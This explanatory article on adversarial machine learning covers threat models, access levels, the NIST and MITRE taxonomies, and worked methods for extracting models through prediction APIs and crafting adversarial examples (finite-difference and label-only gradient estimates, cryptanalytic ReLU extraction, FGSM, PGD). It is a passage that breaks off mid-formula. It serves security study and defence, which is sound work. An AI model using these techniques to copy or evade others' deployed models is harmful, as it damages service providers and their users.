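# Security of machine-learning endpoints: from attacks on a local model file to attacks on a deployed web API

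## What an attacker can reach: a model file and a prediction endpoint

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose constants a computer has fitted to examples. Training produces a file that contains the architecture (the layout of the function) and the parameters, or weights (the fitted numbers, often many millions of them). Anyone who holds the file can run, inspect and alter it. Many companies keep the file to themselves and offer the model through a prediction endpoint, a web address that accepts an input, runs the model on the company's machines and returns an output.

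Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such models. An attacker may want to disguise an input so that the model misjudges it, copy the model, learn about its training data, or disable the service. An attacker who has the model file can prepare any of these attacks in private, while one who has only the endpoint must send each trial to the provider and sees only the reply. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, that most early studies gave the attacker full access to the model. How far those results apply to a customer of a web service depends on what that customer can see, send, repeat and afford.

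### One classifier, from saved file to web service

Take an image classifier that names the object in a photograph. On its developer's laptop a short program loads the file, hands it an array of numbers and reads off a score for each class. To sell the same classifier as a web service, the provider builds a serving pipeline around it, and every request passes through these steps:

1. Login. The server checks an account name or key, so that the provider knows whom to bill and whom to block.
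2. Decoding. The upload arrives as a compressed file such as a JPEG. The server unpacks it into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value.
3. Resizing. The server scales the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long and cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. It converts the colour values to a range from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean from each and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red).
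4. Model. The network turns the resulting 150,528 numbers into one score per class, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Output formatting. The server keeps the five likeliest classes, attaches their names and sends the list back.
6. Logging. The provider records who sent what and when, and can compare the request with earlier ones.

The sizes and colour constants come from PyTorch's *Source code for ts.torch_handler.image_classifier*, part of TorchServe, a program that puts models behind a web address. The cut-off at five is also TorchServe's default, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe default inference handlers*, which includes a notice that TorchServe is no longer actively maintained. Providers often add filters before or after the model. For a language model, the software tokenises the input instead of resizing it, splitting the text into numbered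 pieces.

These steps matter to an attacker because they change the input before it reaches the model. Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels. The server shrinks it to 341 by 256, so that each new pixel represents a patch of about three by three old ones, and then crops it, keeping roughly 57% of the area. Changes near the left or right edge never reach the model, and a change to a single pixel in the middle blurs into its neighbours in a way that depends on the resizing method. PyTorch documents the method for this handler (bilinear interpolation with antialiasing), but a customer of a closed service has no such documentation.

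*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the service as computing f(ex(M)), where M is the raw input, ex is the processing that turns it into numbers, and f is the model. In the paper's terms, a query is direct when the attacker can choose the numbers that go into f, and indirect when the attacker can choose only M. The function ex is usually many-to-one (different uploads can turn into the same numbers), and the attacker may not know what it does.

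A much smaller model shows the same thing with figures that anyone can check. It is a logistic model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias and squeezes the sum into a probability. This one has two features, x₁ and x₂, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5))

The model picks class 1 whenever p, the probability of class 1, is above one half. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.818, so the model picks class 1.

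Someone with this model's file can read the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5 directly. A customer sees 0.818, or perhaps only "class 1", but a few well-chosen queries can be enough to work out the three numbers. If the service rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before running the model, a customer who sends (1.2, 0.9) gets the reply for (1, 1), which is 0.818. Someone who runs the file directly on (1.2, 0.9) gets a sum of 2.0 and a probability of 0.881, which is correct for the model but differs from the service's reply.

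### Goal, knowledge, actions and budget

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, possible actions and budget. Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier only because they assumed different attackers.

Evasion is the goal that researchers have studied most in image classifiers. The attacker takes an input x that the model classifies correctly and adds a small change δ, so that the model misclassifies the altered input x + δ, called an adversarial example. Testers usually cap the size of δ at a perturbation limit, ε, so that a person would still see the same picture. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong class.

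In an extraction attack, the attacker wants the model itself or a copy that behaves like it. Tramèr and colleagues describe three motives: to stop paying for each query, to get at private training data more easily, and to prepare an evasion attack against a spam or malware filter. Achieving one goal can therefore help with another. An attacker who starts as a customer and makes a good enough copy can then work much like someone who has the model file.

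Other attackers want information about the training data. In membership inference, they try to learn whether a given record, such as one patient's, was in the training set. In reconstruction, they try to recover the content of records, and in property inference, they look for facts about the data as a whole.

Disruption means making the service slow, expensive or unavailable. An attacker may be able to do this with a flood of ordinary requests, or with a few inputs built to consume as much computing as possible. An attacker who has the model file harms nobody by overloading their own copy, but they can use it to search for such inputs and send them to the provider later.

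Suya and colleagues also sort attackers by the data they start with, according to how closely it resembles the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. When a commercial service keeps its training data secret, it is realistic to assume that the attacker's data overlaps with it partially or not at all. Suya and colleagues found no attack that assumed plenty of data with only partial overlap, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect somewhat similar pictures from the internet.

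An attacker of a finished model can mostly only alter the inputs that the model will process and send queries. Fees, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion restrict how many queries the attacker can send, and each query takes time.

### Levels of access

The usual labels for an attacker's access are white-box, black-box and grey-box. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. One with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between. Black-box access varies because services differ in how much information they return.

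| Access | What the attacker sees | What they can compute | What they can repeat unobserved | Who is realistically there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Architecture, parameters and every intermediate value | Outputs and exact gradients for any input | Everything, on their own machine | Holder of open weights; insider; thief; owner of a device that stores the model unprotected |
| Sealed copy on the attacker's hardware | Outputs, possibly with all scores | Gradient estimates from as many trials as they like | All queries; the parameters stay hidden | Owner of a device that keeps the model in a secure enclave |
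| Endpoint with all scores | The probability of every class | How a change moves each probability; gradient estimates | Only work on a local substitute model | Customer of a service with few classes; employee who can query an internal version |
| Endpoint with top-k scores | The probabilities of the k likeliest classes | The same, for as long as the class of interest stays on the list | Only work on a local substitute model | Paying customer of a typical image-labelling service |
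| Endpoint with label only | The name of the winning class | Whether a change has crossed the line between classes | Only work on a local substitute model | User of a product that answers "match" or "no match" |

Access is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights, because the attacker can download the file. If a company builds a service on that model, the attacker already has most of the target and lacks only the company's adjustments and pipeline. An insider may have the file itself, or may have grey-box access and see only the raw scores that the company withholds from customers.

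Owning a device may not give an attacker access to the model file. A phone or camera that runs a model locally has to store it in some form, and a skilled owner may be able to copy it out. The manufacturer can prevent this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that runs the model without exposing its contents. Suya and colleagues give this setup as their example of unlimited black-box access. The owner cannot read the weights, but no provider counts the queries, so a defence that relies on monitoring traffic would not work.

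The attacker a web service faces every day is a paying customer. Customers usually get top-k scores, meaning scores for only the k most likely classes, because nobody wants a list of thousands of near-zero probabilities. At the time of the survey, Google's Cloud Vision service drew on tens of thousands of labels, and the image service Clarifai returned scores for at most 200 classes. In the two-feature model, a top-1 score reveals both probabilities, because 0.818 for one class leaves 0.182 for the other. With 1,000 classes and a top-5 list, the attacker can't see the scores for the other 995. Although most customers of image services get top-k scores, Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for such replies in the literature up to 2023, compared with dozens for complete scores and for labels alone.

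Some attackers see no output from the target model before the real attack. The survey's example is a malware author who knows that the victim runs a classifier but cannot query it. The malware author has to prepare the attack on local models and hope that it transfers, meaning that an input crafted against one model also fools another.

A provider can change its customers' level of access through a product decision. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, BigML users could download a trained model, while Amazon and Google only let users query theirs. All three returned confidence scores with the label.

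### What the attacker loses with the file

The largest loss for an attacker who has only the endpoint is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. In the two-feature model, the sum rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂, so an attacker with the file knows which way to change each input. For the image classifier, standard software computes all 150,528 of these rates in one backward pass through the network. Measuring them one at a time through the endpoint would take a baseline query plus one for each number, or 150,529 queries for a single image. Practical black-box attacks use rougher estimates and far fewer queries.

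An attacker might try to use gradients from another model. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea as a way to help customers get better accuracy from an image service on degraded photographs. It compared the gradients of different architectures and found a similarity of about 0.0006, practically zero. This suggests that a local model with a different architecture gives a poor approximation of the target model's gradient. However, these were gradients of the model's uncertainty, and an attacker would optimise something else, so the result does not rule out attacks that transfer between models.

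An attacker limited to the endpoint also loses control over the exact input format. Someone with the model file can feed the network any array, including values that an ordinary JPEG or PNG can't store because it records each colour in 256 steps. A tester who skips the decoding and resizing may find a tiny change that works on the array but disappears when someone saves the array as an image and uploads it.

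An attacker with a model file also has more privacy than one who must query an endpoint. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers who take a model away to craft and check their inputs offline, where the victim can hardly detect them. Its entry on black-box attacks points out that the victim may be monitoring the endpoint. The difference is smaller for an attacker who uses both, because someone who has prepared offline may need only a query or two to confirm the result, and MITRE notes that so few queries are hard to spot.

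A model file also stays the same, whereas the provider of a prediction service can replace the model, change how inputs are resized or add a filter without telling anyone. An attack that worked one day may fail the next without the attacker knowing why. This is also a problem for researchers, because nobody can rerun their tests on a version that no longer exists.

An attacker who runs a local model file gets the same answer each time from the same input and settings, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A prediction endpoint's answers may vary, because the service may run two versions side by side or add noise to its scores, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the score moves from 0.81 to 0.82 after the attacker changes the input, they need more queries to find out whether the change caused it.

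A customer who attacks the endpoint has one advantage over someone who holds the model file, because each query tests the real system, with its decoder, filters and current settings. An attack that succeeds there has already worked against the service. Someone who attacks the file alone still has to find out whether the attack works through the full pipeline, and will miss any weakness in the pipeline itself.

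### The NIST and MITRE categories

Two public reference works give these positions official names, which differ slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It sorts attackers' goals against predictive models, such as classifiers, into three families. Evasion is an integrity violation, and disruption is an availability breakdown. Extraction and attacks on training data are both privacy compromises, because the field uses "privacy" for the secrecy of the model as well as the data. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions on how a model is used.

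Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Control of test data and query access matter most against a finished model. The other four are control of the training data, of the model and of the source code, and a limit on the attacker's power over training labels. These mainly describe attacks on a model's development. The list has no separate entry for the number of queries, so a reader has to check the underlying study to learn whether an attack took a hundred or a million.

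NIST's definition of a white-box attacker is stricter than common usage because it requires the attacker to have the training data as well as the architecture. Most researchers call someone who downloads open weights but has never seen the training data a white-box attacker, whereas NIST gives this combination as an example of a grey-box attacker. Zhang and colleagues instead use "grey-box" for access to a model's intermediate values without the full set of parameters. Anyone comparing studies should check what the attacker had and not rely on the label.

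Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on interfaces provided for normal use. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, a page in the HEART library's documentation for testers, also treats white-box attacks as the defender's worst case, but adds that they can fail despite the attacker's knowledge. A failed white-box attack may therefore show only that the tester chose a poor method.

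MITRE starts from how an attacker gets to the model and has four categories:

- Full AI Model Access covers the architecture, the parameters and the list of classes. It corresponds to the first row of the table and, unlike NIST's white-box, does not require the training data.
- AI Model Inference API Access covers legitimate use of an endpoint, whatever the reply contains. All-scores, top-k and label-only access fall together here.
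- AI-Enabled Product or Service covers indirect use, where the attacker works through an application that has a model somewhere inside.
- Physical Environment Access covers attackers who change what a camera or other sensor picks up and never touch a file or an endpoint.

The entry on API access notes that many products run on the same few large models, so an attacker can open an account with the model's provider, look for weaknesses there and then use them against another company's application. That company's own logs would not record this earlier testing.

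Each technique in the catalogue also has a maturity rating. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define "Feasible" as shown in research, "Demonstrated" as shown in a red-team exercise (an attack that testers stage) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by a threat actor in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, API access and access through a product are Realized, while full model access and physical access are Demonstrated. MITRE rates model extraction as Realized, denial of service as Demonstrated, and membership inference as only Feasible. The ratings can change quickly because MITRE (2026) now releases the catalogue monthly.

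MITRE's marks are too coarse to show that real attackers use endpoints and only academics attack files. They record the strongest kind of evidence for a technique, but not how often anyone uses it. Offline work on a stolen file also leaves few traces for an investigator to report, and MITRE does rate the theft of AI artefacts or related information by ordinary hacking as Realized.

The two works also differ in how much of the service they cover. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. MITRE includes them, with an entry for attackers who exploit a bug in a public-facing application. MITRE's catalogue would therefore cover a flaw in the image decoder that an attacker reaches by uploading a picture, but NIST's would not.

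## What theory says an attacker can learn from queries alone

An attacker with only query access never sees a model's parameters, but every reply depends on them. If the attacker knows the formula the model uses, each reply gives an equation with the parameters as unknowns. The number of replies the attacker needs depends on how complicated the formula is and how much of the output the service returns.

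### Solving for the weights

The simplest case is the logistic model, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and z is the weighted sum w·x + b. An attacker can recover z from p, because the odds p / (1 − p) equal e^z. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can compute the log-odds on the left-hand side from the reply, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknowns. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all. With two features, three queries are independent if their points do not lie on one line.

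For the two-feature model with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, three queries give these replies:

| Query | Exact reply | Log-odds | Reply rounded to two decimals | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622459 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924142 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | 0.377541 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The first query gives the bias, 0.5. The second gives w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1. With the rounded replies, the same subtraction gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The copy is slightly less confident than the original, but if both features range from 0 to 1, they classify only about one point in 6,000 differently.

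Rounding the returned probability p hides more when the model is very confident. An error of 0.005 in p becomes an error of roughly 0.005 / (p(1 − p)) in the log-odds, which is 0.02 at p = 0.5 but about 0.5 at p = 0.99. An attacker can limit the effect of rounding by choosing inputs with scores near one half, or by sending extra queries and fitting the weights to all the replies. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to two or three decimals weakened their attacks without stopping them.

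Using unrounded scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to recover logistic models trained on public data sets. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

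Models with several classes give the attacker more equations per query. In a softmax model, the usual multiclass extension of logistic regression, the log of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in the input. A full list of scores therefore gives one linear equation for each class after the first, while a top-k list gives equations only for the classes it includes.

A neural network with a hidden layer has no such direct solution. The attacker has to start with a guess and adjust it until the copy reproduces the replies, much as in ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,225 unknowns. With 4,450 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.89% of test inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.96%. The method does not work on decision trees, whose scores stay constant within regions of the input and jump between them.

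### Finding the boundary from labels

If the service returns only the winning class, the attacker cannot compute the log-odds but can still locate the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another. For the two-feature model, the boundary is the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0.

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, such as (0, 0), which is in class 1, and (0, 3), which is in class 0. The boundary must cross the segment between them. The midpoint, (0, 1.5), is in class 0, so the attacker looks for a crossing below 1.5. Queries at 0.75, 0.375 and 0.5625 return classes 0, 1 and 0, which place the crossing between 0.375 and 0.5625 (its true position is 0.5). Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries shrink the original 3 units to about 0.000003.

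Two crossing points determine the line, and d independent points determine the boundary of a model with d features. The attacker still cannot learn the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights and bias to (4, −2) and 1 changes the probabilities but not the labels. A label-only attacker can therefore copy all the model's decisions without learning that it gives (1, 1) a score of 0.818.

An attacker may not need the whole model to get past a filter. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that an attacker can evade a linear classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Their attack relies on line searches like the one above. Suppose the attacker starts from (1, 1), which the two-feature model puts in class 1 with a sum of 1.5, and wants class 0. Lowering x₁ alone changes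 the label after 0.75 units, while raising x₂ alone changes it after 1.5 units. Each distance is 1.5 divided by the size of that feature's weight, so the attacker can tell that x₁'s weight is twice the size of x₂'s. The directions show that x₁'s weight is positive and x₂'s is negative.

To evade with the smallest total change, the attacker should lower only x₁, the feature with the largest weight, by slightly more than 0.75. If each feature can instead change by at most ε, as in many image tests, the attacker should change both. The sum then falls by 3ε, so any ε above 0.5 is enough. With d features, the attacker needs about d searches, and each extra binary digit of precision requires one more query per search.

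Tramèr and colleagues ran the Lowd and Meek attack on their logistic models and needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. They found a method that needs fewer queries if the attacker can accept some errors. The attacker trains a local copy, queries the points where the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that matched the target on over 99% of inputs.

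### Estimating a gradient

An attacker who only wants to alter one image can skip the weights and estimate the gradient at that image. For a score f, a small step h and feature number i, the two-sided finite difference is

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of one unit in feature i and none in the others. At (1, 1) in the two-feature model, the true rate of change of p with x₁ is 0.2983. A step of h = 0.1 gives 0.2985. The one-sided version, which compares the raised value with the starting value, gives 0.280.

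Rounding does more harm here than in equation-solving because the attacker subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With scores rounded to two decimals, a step of 0.1 still gives an estimate of 0.30, but a step of 0.01 gives 0.5. With a step of 0.001, both scores round to 0.82 and the estimate is zero. The attacker therefore has to take larger steps, which can make the estimate inaccurate if the function curves sharply between the two queried points.

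The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient rises with the size of the input. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so one two-sided estimate takes 301,056 queries, whereas an attacker with the model file needs only one backward pass. An iterative attack needs a new gradient after every step, so ten steps would take a remote attacker more than three million queries.

A cheaper estimate changes all the numbers at once, in random directions. The attacker draws n random vectors uᵢ, with each entry from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

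∇f ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the step. Researchers know this estimator from natural evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods. For small σ, each bracket is approximately 2σ times the slope of f in direction uᵢ. Directions that raise the score therefore get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative one. The random parts cancel on average, and the sum tends towards the true gradient.

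With few directions, most of the estimate is noise. For n directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n / (n + d)), where 1 means perfect alignment. For the image above, 50 directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of about 0.02. A step along this estimate changes the score about 2% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries. The alignment grows only with the square root of the number of directions, so an attacker does better with many rough steps than with a few accurate ones. The attacker can also change blocks of neighbouring pixels together, which reduces the number of dimensions to search.

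The same idea works with labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, set out a formulation that starts from the distance to the boundary in a direction v:

g(v) = min { r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

Here F is the classifier and y the correct label. Binary search finds g(v), and the attacker then looks for the direction in which this distance is shortest. They draw random nudges nᵢ, typically 200 of them, and estimate

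∇g(v) ≈ Σ sign[g(v + τnᵢ) − g(v)] · nᵢ

with a small constant τ. Computing each new distance would take a fresh binary search, but its sign takes only one query. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction and checks whether the label has changed. In high dimensions, keeping only the signs reduces the alignment by a factor of about √(2/π), or 0.8. Labels near the boundary are therefore almost as useful as scores for choosing a direction, although the attacker has to search for the boundary again after each step.

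An attacker also does not need the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the correct signs for the largest 20–30% of gradient entries were enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, standard collections of small and large photographs respectively. An attacker would thus need 301,056 queries to get a gradient as accurate as the one from the file, but an evasion attack may succeed with far fewer.

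### The kinks of a ReLU network

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* how to recover a neural network's parameters almost exactly from its replies, whereas fitting a copy to those replies gives an approximation. They treated the problem like an attack on a cipher, in which the attacker chooses inputs and works out the secret key from the outputs.

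The attack relies on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU to the result. This makes the network linear within each region of the input space. Its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker looks for inputs where the slope changes.

A network with one hidden neuron shows how a kink reveals the weights:

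f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1

As the attacker increases x₁ along its axis, the output stays at 1 until x₁ = −0.25 and then rises. The attacker then computes the second difference, f(x + h·e) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e), at the kink (−0.25, 0) with h = 0.1. This quantity is zero away from kinks. Changing x₁ gives 1.6 − 2 + 1 = 0.6, which is 6 after dividing by h. The same calculation for x₂ gives 3. Raising both features together gives 3, which is 6 − 3 rather than 6 + 3, so the two weights have opposite signs.

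The attacker now knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the position of the kink gives the bias on the same scale. They cannot separate the neuron's incoming weights from the outgoing weight of 3, but they don't need to, because a neuron with weights (6, −3), bias 1.5 and outgoing weight 1 computes the same function. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers every neuron in the first layer, subtracts the layer's effect and repeats the process on the next one.

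Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The attack took roughly three million queries, or about 30 per parameter, but the attacker received the network's raw output at full precision.

An attacker cannot tell from the location of a kink which side is active, since max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend at the same place. In the example, the inactive side can be identified because it is flat, but in a deep network other neurons produce slopes on both sides. Trying every combination of signs takes time that doubles with each neuron, which restricted the 2020 attack to fairly shallow networks. In 2024, cryptographers published a polynomial-time method for finding the signs, which also uses raw outputs.

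### From raw outputs to labels

Most customers never see raw outputs. An attacker who sees only labels gets no second differences, because the label stays the same as the input crosses nearly every kink. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first label-only attack that in theory recovers an equivalent ReLU network, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

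Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed to remove this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented at a cryptography conference in 2025. The decision boundary is flat within each linear region and usually bends where it meets a kink. An attacker can find one boundary point by binary search, then move along the boundary until it changes direction. The bend reveals a neuron that the label alone would not. With enough bends for the same neuron, the attacker can solve for its weights up to a sign, then determine the sign with another walk along the boundary.

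The main demonstration was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the sign-finding step in this test used white-box access. The program calculated the direction of the boundary from the true parameters and used the network's internal values to detect when a neuron switched. The experiment supports the attack's geometry, but it does not show that a customer could carry out the attack. A later version of the original work did include a complete black-box run, but on an artificial network with weights chosen to make the signs easy to find.

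The claim of polynomial time also has a gap. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found neurons in trained networks that were active for practically every input. Such a neuron hardly ever produces a bend, yet it affects all later layers, so an attacker who ignores it gets a faulty copy. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches it off can grow exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues instead infer the neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays active, which may be enough for an attacker.

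In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks without access to their internals. They calculated the signs from boundary points already collected, which needs no further queries, instead of using the walk. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. The networks had been trained on pictures of digits or clothing, but the test inputs were random noise, so these figures do not directly measure agreement on ordinary uploads.

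The attack took 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network, with about 13,500 parameters, and 106 billion for each six-layer network, with about 14,100. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up another part of the attack, the grouping of boundary points by neuron, by several orders of magnitude, and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional image network. The speedup reduces the attacker's computing time but not the number of queries.

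### Whether a real endpoint meets the assumptions

These extraction methods assume an idealised service, often called an oracle, which calculates exactly, accepts any input, never changes and answers unlimited queries. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues requires 64-bit arithmetic and knowledge of the architecture. They considered only one of its assumptions essential, that the network uses ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the architecture.

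**Exact arithmetic.** Second differences magnify small errors. If a service rounds its output to two decimals, the combined error of the three terms can reach 0.02, and dividing by h = 0.001 turns this into an error of 20 in the slope. A larger h reduces the error but may reach past the next kink. If the service returns probabilities instead of raw outputs, the attacker can recover the difference between two raw outputs by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, provided the probabilities have enough decimals.

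The label-only attacks need to place points extremely close to the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues recovered weights to within about 0.00001 by sending arbitrary real numbers, including negative ones. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour, so a binary search on a single pixel can get no more precise after eight queries. Preprocessing can also block an attack. The Lowd and Meek method fails when a service converts categories into sets of zeros and ones, because the attacker can no longer move in a straight line through the model's inputs. Repeatedly retraining a local copy still worked about as well as before in Tramèr and colleagues' tests of this case.

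Some preprocessing does not make extraction harder. If a service only rescales its inputs before passing them to a model whose first layer is linear, the attacker can treat the rescaling as part of that layer and extract both together. The copy then works on the same uploads as the original, so a customer could use it instead of paying for the service. This method fails if the service also rounds or compresses uploads before they reach the model.

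Equation-solving requires all the replies to come from the same parameters. If the provider replaces the model during the attack, the attacker gets equations for two different models. Random noise is easier to handle, because the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, but reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. In a binary search, one wrong label can send all later queries into the wrong half of the interval.

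**No query limit.** In 2016 Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and replied in about a tenth of a second, according to Tramèr and colleagues. At that price and speed, with one query at a time, the methods would cost:

| Target | Reply | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, about 40 features | Score | 41 | 4 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| The same model, Lowd and Meek attack | Label | 2,050 | 3 minutes | 21 cents |
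| One two-sided gradient, 224 × 224 colour image | Score | 301,056 | 8 hours | $30 |
| ReLU network, 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Raw output | 3 million | 3.4 days | $300 |
| ReLU network, 4 hidden layers, 13,500 parameters | Label | 5.3 billion | 17 years | $530,000 |
| ReLU network, 6 hidden layers, 14,100 parameters | Label | 106 billion | 335 years | $10.6 million |

An attacker could save time by sending queries in parallel, but a provider would probably notice billions of them. Almost any customer could afford the theoretical attack on simple models. The attack on deep networks that return only labels makes sense mainly against a sealed copy on the attacker's own hardware, and even then the published targets are tiny compared with commercial models. Large language models have a different structure, and the best-known exact result for them uses the rank of their outputs to recover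 only the last of their many layers.

These query counts are above the minimum set by information theory. A label from a ten-class model carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so recovering 13,500 parameters to 17 bits each, a precision of about 0.00001, takes at least about 70,000 labels. The 2026 attack used about 75,000 times as many, nearly all of them to collect boundary points. Ito and colleagues name collecting these points with fewer queries as an important direction for future work.

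## Tests with the model file in hand

A tester who holds the model file can compute exact gradients as often as they like while searching for the most damaging change within the perturbation limit.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest such search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss J, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class y. The tester computes how J changes with each input number, keeps only the signs and moves every number by the full ε:

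x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The size of each gradient entry does not matter, because every number may change by up to ε and a smaller change would leave part of that allowance unused.

For the two-feature model with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, take the input (0.4, 0.7), whose correct class is 1, and ε = 0.25:

1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.6, so p is 0.646 and the model picks class 1.
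2. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) · (2, −1), or about (−0.71, 0.35).
3. The signs are (−1, +1), so the tester lowers x₁ and raises x₂.
4. The new input is (0.15, 0.95).
5. The sum is now 0.3 − 0.95 + 0.5 = −0.15, p is 0.463, and the model picks class 0.

When each feature can change by at most ε, the largest possible drop in a linear model's sum is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and FGSM achieves it exactly. For this model, the largest drop is 3ε, which is 0.75 here. The tester can therefore also prove that no allowed change moves this input into class 0 at any ε below 0.2.

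Random changes are far weaker than FGSM. Within the same limit of 0.25, only about 2% of them flip the class, and the gap widens as the input grows. In a linear model with 150,528 weights of equal size, the FGSM changes would all add up, while random changes of ±ε would mostly cancel. FGSM would move the sum about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random changes typically would.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

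### Several steps and several starts

In a deep network the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, and the slope can change within the allowed range. A tiny network with one input shows the problem:

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.1x − max(0, x − 0.5)

Suppose the network outputs class 1 when f is positive, and the tester starts at x = 0 with ε = 1. The slope there is 0.1, so FGSM lowers x to −1, where f is 0.1 and the class stays the same. The attack fails even though an adversarial example exists at x = 1, where f is −0.2.

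Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more thoroughly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test with this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

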